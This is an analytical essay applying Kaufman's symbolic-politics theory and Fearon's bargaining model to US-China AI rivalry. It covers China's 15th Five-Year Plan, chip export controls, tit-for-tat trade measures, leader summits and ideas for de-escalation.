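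The opening chapter of China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is the most fearful passage in any of these documents. In EUCLERA's English translation, the *Outline* warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry among major countries is "growing more intricate and intense than ever". Chinese officials have long used "hegemony" to refer to American power, so their readers will know which country is meant. Yet the planners' response is to "focus on managing our own affairs well", and they hope to secure "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". The White House's Action Plan seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which rules out sharing the lead.

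The planners use more warlike language when they turn to self-reliance. In a section titled "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies", they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) gives the phrase as "extraordinary measures", which sounds more alarming in English. Anyone who judges Chinese intentions by the tone of a translation should compare at least two translations.

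In the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's planners mention AGI in a list, encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), reviews all 30 mentions of AI and finds this the most novel. The term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in the Politburo in 2023. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) likewise calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But aisafetychina considers the wording deliberately cautious, and notes that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the associations of "AGI" in English. Bequelin thinks the Chinese term suggests something in wide use. The planners also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence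 system", which they list under brain science.

The plan's AI chapters call for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, which would be odd if the government were already running a crash programme. They contain no budget. The plan's general targets are for total research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year and for core digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5 percent in 2024. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning agency, cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council chose in 2017.

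A commentary in Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", whereas Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, saw a full embrace and "a lot of hype". Both descriptions can be right, because the planners are restrained about the most advanced models but very ambitious about putting AI to use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also identifies deployment as the priority.

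### Counting words in American and Chinese documents

Quotations can be selective, so a systematic comparison is useful. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) compares 16 American government documents with four national and 28 local Chinese ones. It counts how often each country's documents name the other country, identifies unusually prominent words in each document, and uses Google's language software to score emotional tone.

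The full report of the American commission that Eric Schmidt chaired mentioned China 205 times. Of the four national Chinese documents, only a white paper on technical standards named America. It did so eight times, mostly alongside Europe or Japan or in connection with an American standards institute. Two local plans also named America, in references to a medical centre in Cleveland and to Utah State University. The American documents contained more emotional language for their length, while the Chinese ones were mostly positive and focused on innovation, industry and applications.

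Hine and Floridi's study is good evidence that the race frame was rare in Chinese AI plans, but its comparison is uneven because Schmidt's commission dealt with national security and the Chinese plans dealt mainly with industry. Chinese military or party papers would be a fairer match, but outsiders seldom see them. Counting country names also misses words such as "hegemony". Hine and Floridi found provincial plans through Google searches and most of the lower-level ones by chance. A tone score may not mean the same thing in two languages. The study also predates ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022.

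Officials can believe in a race without mentioning it in their plans. Hine and Floridi themselves cite a 2019 report in which Gregory Allen wrote that China considered itself in a "race of two giants" with the United States.

### Competition to serve a slogan

Chinese officials have to please their superiors, though they have no opposition party to call them soft. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that many of Beijing's grand policy phrases are slogans rather than finished strategies. The central government introduces a phrase without defining it clearly, and ministries, provinces, companies and scholars compete to define it, partly to show loyalty and partly to win support for things they already wanted.

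AI policy has followed this pattern for a decade. In 2016 the government issued an AI plan under an earlier slogan, "Internet+" (CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). After the 2017 plan, the industry ministry added its own three-year plan with concrete metrics (translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, 2018). Separate documents under the AI+ slogan have since followed for education, energy and manufacturing, and the manufacturing document promises 1,000 benchmark enterprises (CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*). Companies join in too. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described a "surge of showmanship" in which every mid-sized technology firm seemed to want a self-driving car to show off.

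Some of the effort is only on paper. Hine and Floridi compared the local plans with the industry ministry's and found more than 400 closely similar passages. Shenzhen and the Nansha district had copied a section on medical research outright. Hine and Floridi wonder whether such plans are a way to tick a box and show loyalty. Bequelin explains that officials have an incentive to do this because their careers depend on measurable targets set from above.

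The competition resembles elite outbidding, since each official gains by promising a little more than neighbouring officials do, and the country may end up with excess capacity. But these officials compete by promising robots, data centres and pilot zones, and they don't have to be more hostile to America to win. Xi can also restrain them, whereas an American president can't stop members of Congress from outbidding one another. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and in its 2026 plan the government promised measures against "vicious competition" in industry.

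In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Zeng argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies and intellectuals, and that historical anxieties about technology helped the appeal succeed. This is the closest Chinese parallel to Kaufman's idea of mobilization. The main difference is that China's leaders were chiefly trying to get their own officials and companies to act, rather than to rouse crowds as Kaufman's leaders do.

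### Nationalist media and the security agencies

Cruder language appears outside the official plans. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a popular post called it a "demon-revealing mirror" held up to American monopoly and hegemony. In Chinese folklore, Bequelin explains, such mirrors expose disguised spirits. The mirror is the kind of symbol Kaufman describes, an old story used to identify an enemy. State outlets also attack American motives, and People's Daily Online has accused Americans of hyping a Chinese AI threat. But censors influence which posts become popular, so it is hard to tell how many people share these views. A loud nationalist press may reflect public anger, official permission or both.

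Security agencies publish less but have more power to act. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, opened a public social media account in 2023 and uses it to warn citizens about foreign spies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets. As with the US China Initiative, a real worry about espionage leads officials to cut the cross-border ties that Kaufman counts among the causes of peace.

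The party also fears disorder at home. Bequelin writes that the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union taught Chinese leaders to find grievances before they became political challenges. AI helps them do that. The extinction they fear is the end of party rule, and an American lead in AI is only one of many things that might cause it. The same fear makes them wary of nationalist crowds, because the party suppresses independent organizing of any kind.

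### Whether Beijing wants AGI first

The published plans do not describe a race to AGI. According to aisafetychina, the previous Five-Year Plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses on productive use, which moves the emphasis away from such a race. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that an AI expert at a leading Chinese university said AGI interested some people in China but was not driving party policy. The expert is anonymous and spoke at a meeting that Kulacki's organization co-hosted to promote cooperation, so the remark adds only a little evidence.

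The government's actions are better evidence of its aims than its words. It encourages companies to publish their models, and Li Qiang praised China's open-source models in his annual report to the legislature in March 2026. A government that expected the first AGI to determine who rules the world would be unlikely to want anyone to be able to download its best models. Chinese leaders have also pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). This put self-reliance ahead of speed, since Nvidia's chips would probably give the companies better models sooner. Both policies could still be part of a plan to win a long race. Openness helps a country that is behind and can end when it catches up, and domestic chips could be worth the delay.

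Some company founders are more ambitious than the planners. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, went further in September 2025 and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. American companies led their government in the same direction, but a Chinese company has much less freedom to set national policy. After regulators suspended the listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for years. The party could take over or stop a private AGI project, but there is no public sign that it has done either.

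Military plans are the largest gap in the evidence. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to help the armed forces adopt advanced civilian technology. The plan doesn't mention AGI in this context, but a secret programme would probably not appear in a public document. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreigners struggle to tell peaceful uses of Chinese technology from military ones because the state is closely tied to business and civilian industry is closely tied to the army. The lack of any mention of a military AGI programme is therefore weaker evidence in China's case than it would be for a country with a free press and an independent legislature.

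On this evidence, the Chinese government is probably not racing to AGI as of 2026, though some leading Chinese companies probably are. This could change quickly. Early signs would include the government steering scarce chips to one or two developers, classifying their research, or telling them to stop publishing their models.

### Which parts of the theory fit

The myths fit Kaufman's theory best. They are old, nearly every schoolchild learns them, and leaders connect them to AI. But they mainly justify resistance to foreign domination, so they fit the 2001 version of the theory better than the 2006 version. China's AI plans come closest to claiming a right to dominate when they set the aim of becoming the world's primary AI centre.

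The fear narrative only partly fits China. Chinese leaders fear containment, dependence on foreign suppliers and disorder at home, and they have reasons for all three. But their published AI plans don't describe coming second in AI as the end of the country, as Vance and Aschenbrenner did for the United States. Chinese leaders also make symbolic appeals, but officials who want a promotion would pursue the plans' targets anyway, so a rationalist can explain their behaviour without myths.

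There is little direct evidence of mass hostility. The best evidence comes from the data-sharing experiment on Chinese internet users, which suggests that leaders could mobilize nationalist feeling. Kaufman's mass-led route is very unlikely in China because the party would break up a movement it did not control. Chinese AI policy also has no clear counterpart to politicians trying to outdo each other in hostility.

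Kaufman's 2019 version, in which a strong organization backs aggressive leaders, fits China better, and the Communist Party is certainly that kind of organization. It is much harder to judge from published plans whether Xi is disposed to aggression over AI. His disposition matters more than an American president's, because Xi would not need to persuade voters or a legislature before starting a race.

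## Action and reaction between Washington and Beijing, and rival explanations

Kaufman's sixth proposition is that growing extremism among one side's leaders radicalizes the other's. But both governments could also become more hostile independently, by following their own plans or reacting to the same advances in technology. Showing a spiral requires evidence that a move in one capital caused a move in the other. That evidence could be a stated reason, a change in a budget or an insider's account.

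### Moves and countermoves since 2017

| First move | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017: China publishes its AI plan | 2018–2021: American officials warn of a Chinese lead, and Congress sets up an AI commission | Strong: Americans named China's plans as a reason |
| October 2022: the US restricts advanced chips and chip-making tools | December 2022: China complains to the World Trade Organization. 2023–2024: it restricts exports of two chip metals and sets up a larger chip fund | Strong for the complaint, mixed for the rest |
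| 2 December 2024: the US restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists about 140 more organizations | 3 December: China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Strong: one day apart, and the ban covers only the US |
| 23 July 2025: the US publishes its AI Action Plan | 26 July: China publishes a plan for global AI governance | Weak: only the order of events |
| July 2025: the US lets Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip | July–August: Chinese regulators question Nvidia and discourage purchases | Fairly strong: a stated reason and insiders' accounts |
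| 29 September 2025: the US extends its export blacklist to subsidiaries | 9 October: China announces broad controls on rare earths | Fairly strong: ten days apart, with Chinese complaints about recent US measures |
| October 2026: the US tells federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | 20 October: China's Commerce Ministry objects | Strong, but only for words |
| 16 November 2026: the US restricts remote access to advanced chips | 17 November: China threatens countermeasures | Strong, but the threat is conditional |

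The sequence of action and reaction has no clear beginning. *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) describes the Third Offset, a 2016 American military strategy that treated China and Russia as "peer adversaries" and relied on AI and unmanned systems to overcome their defences. A Chinese official could therefore call China's 2017 AI plan a response to the United States. The American reaction to China's plans is easier to document. In 2018 Vice President Mike Pence cited an earlier industrial plan, Made in China 2025, as proof that the Communist Party wanted to control "90 percent of the world's most advanced industries", including AI.

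China's drive for its own chips is only partly a response to the US export controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and another in 2019. In May 2024 it added a third, of 344 billion yuan, about as large as the first two combined. The controls may well have increased the spending, but Beijing had already wanted self-sufficiency for years. When the Commerce Ministry restricted exports of gallium and germanium in July 2023, it gave national security as the reason. Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, was franker, telling the state newspaper China Daily that the restrictions were only the beginning of China's countermeasures.

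China's AI governance plan of July 2025 was probably not a response to the American policy released three days earlier. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it "Beijing's response", but they offer no evidence beyond the dates, and they disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that part of their article. Li Qiang presented the plan at a conference that Shanghai has hosted since 2018, and officials could hardly have drafted it and cleared it with other ministries in three days. The timing of the American policy came from a 180-day deadline that Trump had set in January.

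That summer also produced the best evidence that American words can affect a Chinese decision. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. China's internet regulator gave a different reason in public when it summoned Nvidia on 31 July, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Anonymous officials may have exaggerated the insult, since Beijing already wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Still, the remarks by Lutnick and the lawmakers made Beijing more suspicious of an American concession.

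The two governments came closest to a spiral that autumn. Under its October rules, China would review case by case any export of rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year. In Kaufman's loop, retaliation discredits moderates and makes the next step worse, but here it led to a deal by showing each government how much damage the other could do.

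### Friendlier summits and angry statements

Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two of these meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. In September the leaders also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

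The friendliness continued despite new restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on what it called "American super intelligence technology", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Because Chinese companies had found that they could rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips, the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It also accused the Americans of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, appealing to an understanding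 that both sides were supposed to want. A month earlier, the ministry had objected in similar terms to the American order against Chinese AI in government offices (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

Xi nonetheless met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that competition would not affect this agreement. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By Kaufman's test, the first statement fits an ordinary security dilemma and the second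 is closer to Kaufman's own version, so one official can hold both views.

The calm may depend on Trump and Xi personally, and so may not last under their successors. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

Public language got harsher even as the leaders became friendlier. On 14 September 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) collected recent American remarks. Trump had answered a question about slowing AI down by saying that whoever wins the race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had called losing America's edge a national security threat. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for slower development, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and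 "vicious competition" would hurt efforts to govern AI.

Chen was writing for Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, so the article is part of the dispute. Its experts warned against using AI governance to lock in a technological advantage, a warning one would expect from the country that is behind. They did not discuss Chinese distillation or the army's plans for AI. But the remarks the article collected were real, and Guo was answering a proposal to slow AI down. Chinese officials can interpret even an American call for caution as a plan to keep China behind.

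If American race language also weakened Chinese officials who wanted safety rules, that would be the best evidence for Kaufman's sixth proposition. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that he lost an argument over safety because of American race language, and the government has kept adding rules for AI while it competes. The closest evidence is the data-sharing experiment on Chinese internet users, who were not making policy.

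*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that describing AI competition as an arms race helps to bring one about. It also argues that races people see as a matter of national survival can encourage cooperation, while races for enabling resources such as chips and computing power are more likely to lead to war. Kaufman would expect nearly the reverse, since in his theory fear for survival makes compromise harder. The events of 2026 fit the thesis a little better, as the two presidents discussed superintelligence and then agreed on a safety channel, while their governments kept fighting over chips.

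On the whole, the evidence is clearer for trade reprisals than for a spiral of radicalization. China often responds to American measures, sometimes within a day, but both governments have also backed down. Each also had reasons of its own for much of what it did.

### Fearon's bargaining problem

Kaufman tested his theory in 2006 by comparing it with two rationalist models. A similar comparison for AI needs at least three rival explanations: security competition under uncertainty, business interest, and the possibility that Americans have correctly understood a real threat.

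James Fearon, whose review with Laitin supplied Kaufman's two cases, gave the standard account of conflict under uncertainty. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, illustrates his point with two countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning a war between them.

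Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, and Weakville can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is at least as good for both as fighting. More generally, if Strongland wins with probability *p*, and war costs Strongland *a* and Weakville *b* as shares of the prize, both will accept any division that gives Strongland between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

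Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still miss such a bargain. First, a government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has an incentive to misrepresent them to get better terms. Second, the two sides may find a good bargain but be unable to promise credibly to keep it.

AI could make both problems worse. A laboratory may keep its best model secret, and it can't easily prove how good the model is without giving something away, as OpenAI did when it released o1. The LessWrong essay treats broken promises as the larger danger. Suppose Strongland is about to build a superintelligence, which will cut Weakville's chance of winning a war from 20 percent to 2. After that, a war would cost Weakville more than it could hope to gain, so it would have to accept whatever Strongland offered, even nothing. Strongland would promise it 15 today, since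 keeping 85 is better than fighting for 70. But nothing would make Strongland keep that promise once it was stronger. Weakville may therefore attack now for an expected 10, although both countries would have preferred the deal.

The argument holds only if everyone can see the shift coming, the shift will be very large, and an attack could stop it. All three conditions are uncertain for AI. The logic also applies to milder conflicts, with an embargo or an expensive crash programme in place of war. Export controls are one way to stop a rival from becoming too strong to bargain with.

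### What each explanation predicts

Neither Kaufman nor Fearon wrote predictions about chip policy, so the table extends their reasoning to it.

| Explanation | When policy hardens | Who speaks first | When the facts change | When a leader softens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic politics | After shocks that work as symbols, or when leaders need support | Leaders and organizations that appeal to national myths | Reassuring facts make little difference | The leader loses support to tougher rivals |
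| Security competition under uncertainty | When officials expect power to shift, or can't check a rival's strength | Defence and intelligence officials | Policy softens once both sides can verify limits | The leader loses only if the other country takes advantage |
| Business interest | When a decision affects companies' sales or costs | Companies and their lobbyists | Policy follows profits more than Chinese conduct | Companies that gain support the leader, and their competitors object |
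| A correct reading of a real threat | After evidence of hostile conduct | Specialists who have seen the evidence | Policy follows the evidence in both directions | Critics point to specific harm |

Security competition and a real threat are easy to confuse because both make officials worry about Chinese power, but the two explanations differ over Chinese intentions. If security competition is the cause, Americans don't know what China would do with better AI and prepare for the worst. If the threat is real, they have correctly judged that China's intentions are threatening. Dodge and Hochberg take the second view, arguing that the two countries want incompatible world orders. They cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and got into roughly four. The report is good evidence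 of espionage, but a state can spy on another without meaning to dominate it.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced computing for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

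The timing of the chip export rules is hard to explain as symbolic politics, because few voters were thinking about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Most Americans disliked China (82 percent had an unfavourable view in a Pew survey that spring), but the public was not demanding such rules. There is clearer evidence of a change in Chinese capability. Analysts had reported in July that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was making more advanced chips than outsiders had expected.

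Specialists spoke first, as we would expect if officials were responding to a shift in power or to a real threat. Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021 that America stay two generations ahead in chips, and several people behind the rules had worked together at CSET or in the White House. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, did not want the rules and had warned investors in August that new licence requirements could cost it $400 million in sales in one quarter. Business interest is a much better explanation for another policy of that summer, the CHIPS and Science Act, which, according to Bode and colleagues, provided around $280 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

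Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just within the export limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover them. This response to changed facts is some evidence of careful threat assessment. The evidence would be stronger if officials had also loosened a rule after reassuring news, but they don't appear to have done so.

Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead is the part that best fits Kaufman's theory, because it has no stopping point and resembles the belief in primacy more than an estimate of what defence requires. But an official who expected AI to shift power suddenly would also want a wide margin, so Fearon's model explains it nearly as well. For 2022, a small group of officials' fear of a shift in power explains more than symbolic politics does. National myths may have helped by making the goal sound natural, so that few people in Washington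 asked whether a smaller lead would be enough.

Biden never softened the controls, so this case can't show what moderation would have cost him.

### Trump's turn toward selling chips

Trump loosened the export controls on AI chips. He let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in July 2025, and in August he agreed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. In December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. According to AsiaOne, the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence in November 2026.

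Business interest explains much of this. Jensen Huang met Trump a few days before the July decision, Nvidia wanted the Chinese market back, and the government would share in the sales. Another decision followed a similar pattern. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes an order on government review of advanced models that Trump postponed in May 2026, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed it. Trump's stated reason was that America was "leading China" and he didn't want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. Ferguson distinguishes the race between companies from the race between the superpowers, and in this case Trump cited the race with China as a reason not to interfere with the companies.

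But China's bargaining power mattered too. Lutnick said that the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. Fearon's model predicts such a deal when each side can hurt the other and both know it. Each government could answer a broken promise by cutting off supplies again, which gave the promises some credibility.

A correct reading of the threat does not explain well why the administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and changed course by July. Nothing reassuring happened in between, and DeepSeek had recently shown how close China was. The supporters' case for keeping China dependent on American chips was just as strong in April.

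Symbolic politics explains how Trump's supporters presented the decision, but not the decision, since their opponents also claimed to be securing American dominance.

China's response is harder to explain by profit. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese AI companies had strong commercial reasons to want better chips, but they had just seen Washington block the H20 and then release it within three months. A company that built its business on American chips could not be sure of getting more. This commitment problem would make a Chinese planner cautious even if nobody in Beijing had taken offence. The national story about foreigners cutting off supplies supports the same policy, and outsiders have no obvious way to separate the two motives.

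In November 2026 American policy hardened again. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the remote-access rule came about a week after the Megaspeed scandal led Huang to resign. The loophole was real, and the scandal made people worry about it more. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as calling the rule both "long-awaited" and a sign of the scandal's influence. If both are right, officials had already identified the problem, and a story about sex and spies gave them the chance to act. Kaufman's theory explains that sort of timing well. The date of the rule's first complete draft would show how much the scandal contributed to it.

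### What softening cost Trump

In Kaufman's account of Sudan and Rwanda, leaders had little choice about embracing hostile policies. Trump, however, was able to keep chip sales going for about a year and hold his summits despite the attacks and the bills in Congress.

Trump's second administration softened the official language on China. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treated China mainly as an economic challenge, while Trump's first-term strategy had called it a revisionist power. They also object to a line in the 2026 defence strategy that "a decent peace" with China is possible. If leaders had to compete to sound hostile, these documents should have become harsher.

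But Trump is a poor test of the general rule. He can't run for president again, Republicans are afraid to attack him, and he earned a reputation for toughness in a trade war. His party's midterm losses had little to do with AI. Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, lost his job, though over a scandal rather than a policy. A Democratic president who sold the same chips might have suffered far more political damage.

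Trump's outlook may explain his moderation better than the absence of punishment does. According to Bode and colleagues, his first administration had three factions on China, and he belonged to the mildest, which wanted better terms of trade and did not call for decoupling. Kaufman's 2019 version of the theory can account for this because it includes the leader's predispositions. It can also explain why moderation brought little punishment, since polls show little mass hostility over AI for a tougher rival to exploit. But the theory predicts that leaders will be punished for moderation only where the public is hostile, so it makes no clear prediction about a public that wants both trade and export controls.

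### The "tech war" as a change of story

Bode, Ducci and Lee argue that the US-China conflict over technology grew out of a gradual change in how American officials talked about China, which made restrictions seem normal. Their account is close to symbolic politics but does not rely on angry crowds or scheming leaders. It also differs from the view of many realists, who treat the conflict as an inevitable result of China's rise. Fearon belongs partly in this camp, since he wrote that his explanations "could just as well be called 'neorealist explanations'".

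A study of 118 official documents on technology and China, dating from January 2009 to March 2024, examined each for a plot, a cast of characters and a lesson. In the early Obama years, the plot was that trade benefits everyone, China was a partner, and the lesson was to cooperate. Obama said in 2009 that Americans admired China's "extraordinary commitment to science and research". In December 2016, he blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of the chip-equipment firm Aixtron's American business on security grounds. Trump's 2017 strategy called the assumptions behind engagement false. The Democratic policy experts Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner reached much the same conclusion in 2018, and Biden's officials kept the new story when they took office.

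Bode and colleagues call these repeated ways of speaking "narrative practices" and deny that anyone planned the change, which is their main disagreement with accounts of propaganda. Their account also improves on Kaufman's elite-led route because it explains why rival administrations sounded so alike and why people who gained nothing from the story repeated it.

The method can't show whether the story changed policy or policy changed the story. Bode and colleagues say they are interpreting how officials made sense of China, not looking for causal mechanisms. Only 15 of their documents come from Obama's eight years, against 48 from Trump's four, so the early story rests on much less material. They also list Chinese actions that made the new story persuasive, including economic pressure on American allies and forced technology transfer, but a realist would list the same actions. Bode and colleagues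 also leave AI itself largely aside.

Trump's chip sales, which came after the period they cover, are harder for them to explain. The story of a contest with China hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but chip policy swung back and forth. A shared story may limit what officials can say in public while still letting them choose very different policies.

### Which explanations can be true together

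Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. China may really be dangerous, and companies may still exaggerate the danger to avoid regulation. Officials who sincerely fear a shift in power may invoke Sputnik because they know that Congress responds to it. For the American side, the most likely combination is that security fears among specialists produced the chip controls, business interests and trade bargaining loosened them, and national myths shaped how everyone defended their position. Symbolic politics would then explain the language best and the decisions least. This judgment rests on two episodes, both about chips, so it may not hold for decisions on safety rules or military AI.

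Some stronger versions of these explanations exclude each other. If companies invented the Chinese threat, Americans can't have perceived it accurately. If the most potent symbol always decided policy, the United States would not have allowed exports of the H200 chip to China. The hardest conflict is between Fearon's account of security competition and Kaufman's, because inspections and reliable promises could ease the kind of competition Fearon describes but not the kind Kaufman does.

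## What the theory recommends for de-escalation and what has been tried

Kaufman's advice on making peace is meant for rivals who don't yet want a compromise, so it starts with each country's domestic politics. Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have mostly tried talks and promises, and they agreed on more in 2026 than in the previous two years.

### Why inspectors are not enough

Kaufman's *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice* compares theories of war that lead to different advice. If uncertainty causes wars, outsiders should monitor and guarantee a deal. If predatory leaders cause them, outsiders should insist on new leaders. If symbolic politics causes them, someone has to change what makes such leaders popular, which Kaufman considers harder. He argues that extremists usually undermine what mediators achieve. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who recommends outside guarantees,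 identifies only one ethnic war, in Rhodesia, that such guarantees were enough to resolve, and Kaufman doubts even that case.

Kaufman (2006), in *Escaping the Symbolic Politics Trap*, argues that peacemakers' usual methods, such as mediation and guarantees, are missing reconciliation. Reconciliation means moderating hostile attitudes, calming each group's fears, and replacing a politics that rewards chauvinism with one that rewards moderation. He recommends adding tools such as leaders' admissions of their own side's misdeeds, media campaigns, and problem-solving workshops for members of both groups.

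Kaufman's main rule in *Modern Hatreds* is that schools and popular culture should not justify murder. His example of what to drop is *The Mountain Wreath*, an epic poem that justifies a massacre of Muslims and that Yugoslav schools taught for generations. He blames Soviet and Yugoslav leaders for never promoting the admission that "We, too, are sometimes wrong." Stories of victimhood are harder to change because they usually exaggerate a real grievance. China's story of humiliation is one example, since foreign powers did most of what it describes.

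Some of Kaufman's advice is of little use in the AI rivalry. In the short run he would limit the opportunity for extremist politics, even if that made political competition somewhat less free, but nobody could or should stop American candidates from campaigning against China. He also suggests that Western governments criticize chauvinist textbooks and give less aid to countries that use them. That approach works on countries that hope to join the West, and China isn't one of them.

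Kaufman's model of success is the reconciliation of France and Germany after the Second World War. It is encouraging but hard to copy, because Germany had lost the war, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and American troops protected them. In 1951 they and four other countries also agreed to put their coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under a common authority. Since the reconciliation involved these controls as well as new textbooks, it can't show that changing attitudes alone would have been enough.

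Macedonia in the 1990s may be a closer match, because its leaders avoided war without a grand reconciliation. According to Kaufman, the government calmed ethnic Macedonians by limiting Albanian refugees from Kosovo, but did nothing that would make the country's own Albanians fear for their existence. Albanian leaders dropped their early demands for secession, and even the most nationalist Macedonian party stayed nationalist without stirring up hatred. This moderation kept the peace for about a decade, until Albanian rebels fought the government for several months in 2001, the year Kaufman's book appeared.

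### One remedy for each part of the theory

Kaufman does not appear to have given any advice on AI. The middle column below summarizes his recommendations for ethnic conflicts, and the right-hand column gives an inferred counterpart for the United States and China.

| Part of the theory | His own advice | Inferred for the AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile national myths | Admit the group's own wrongs and stop teaching stories that justify killing | Tell true stories in which the other country is a partner or an ordinary competitor |
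| Fear for survival | Calm each group's fear of extinction | State what the rival can do, how certain officials are, and what losing the lead would cost |
| Outbidding and hostile mobilization | Build a politics that rewards moderation | Protect moderates, for instance with sponsors from both parties |
| Weak ties across borders | Hold problem-solving workshops | Keep scientific exchanges and official channels open during disputes |
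| Security dilemma | Convince both sides that compromise is a good idea | Restrain both countries at once, on terms that each leader can call a success |

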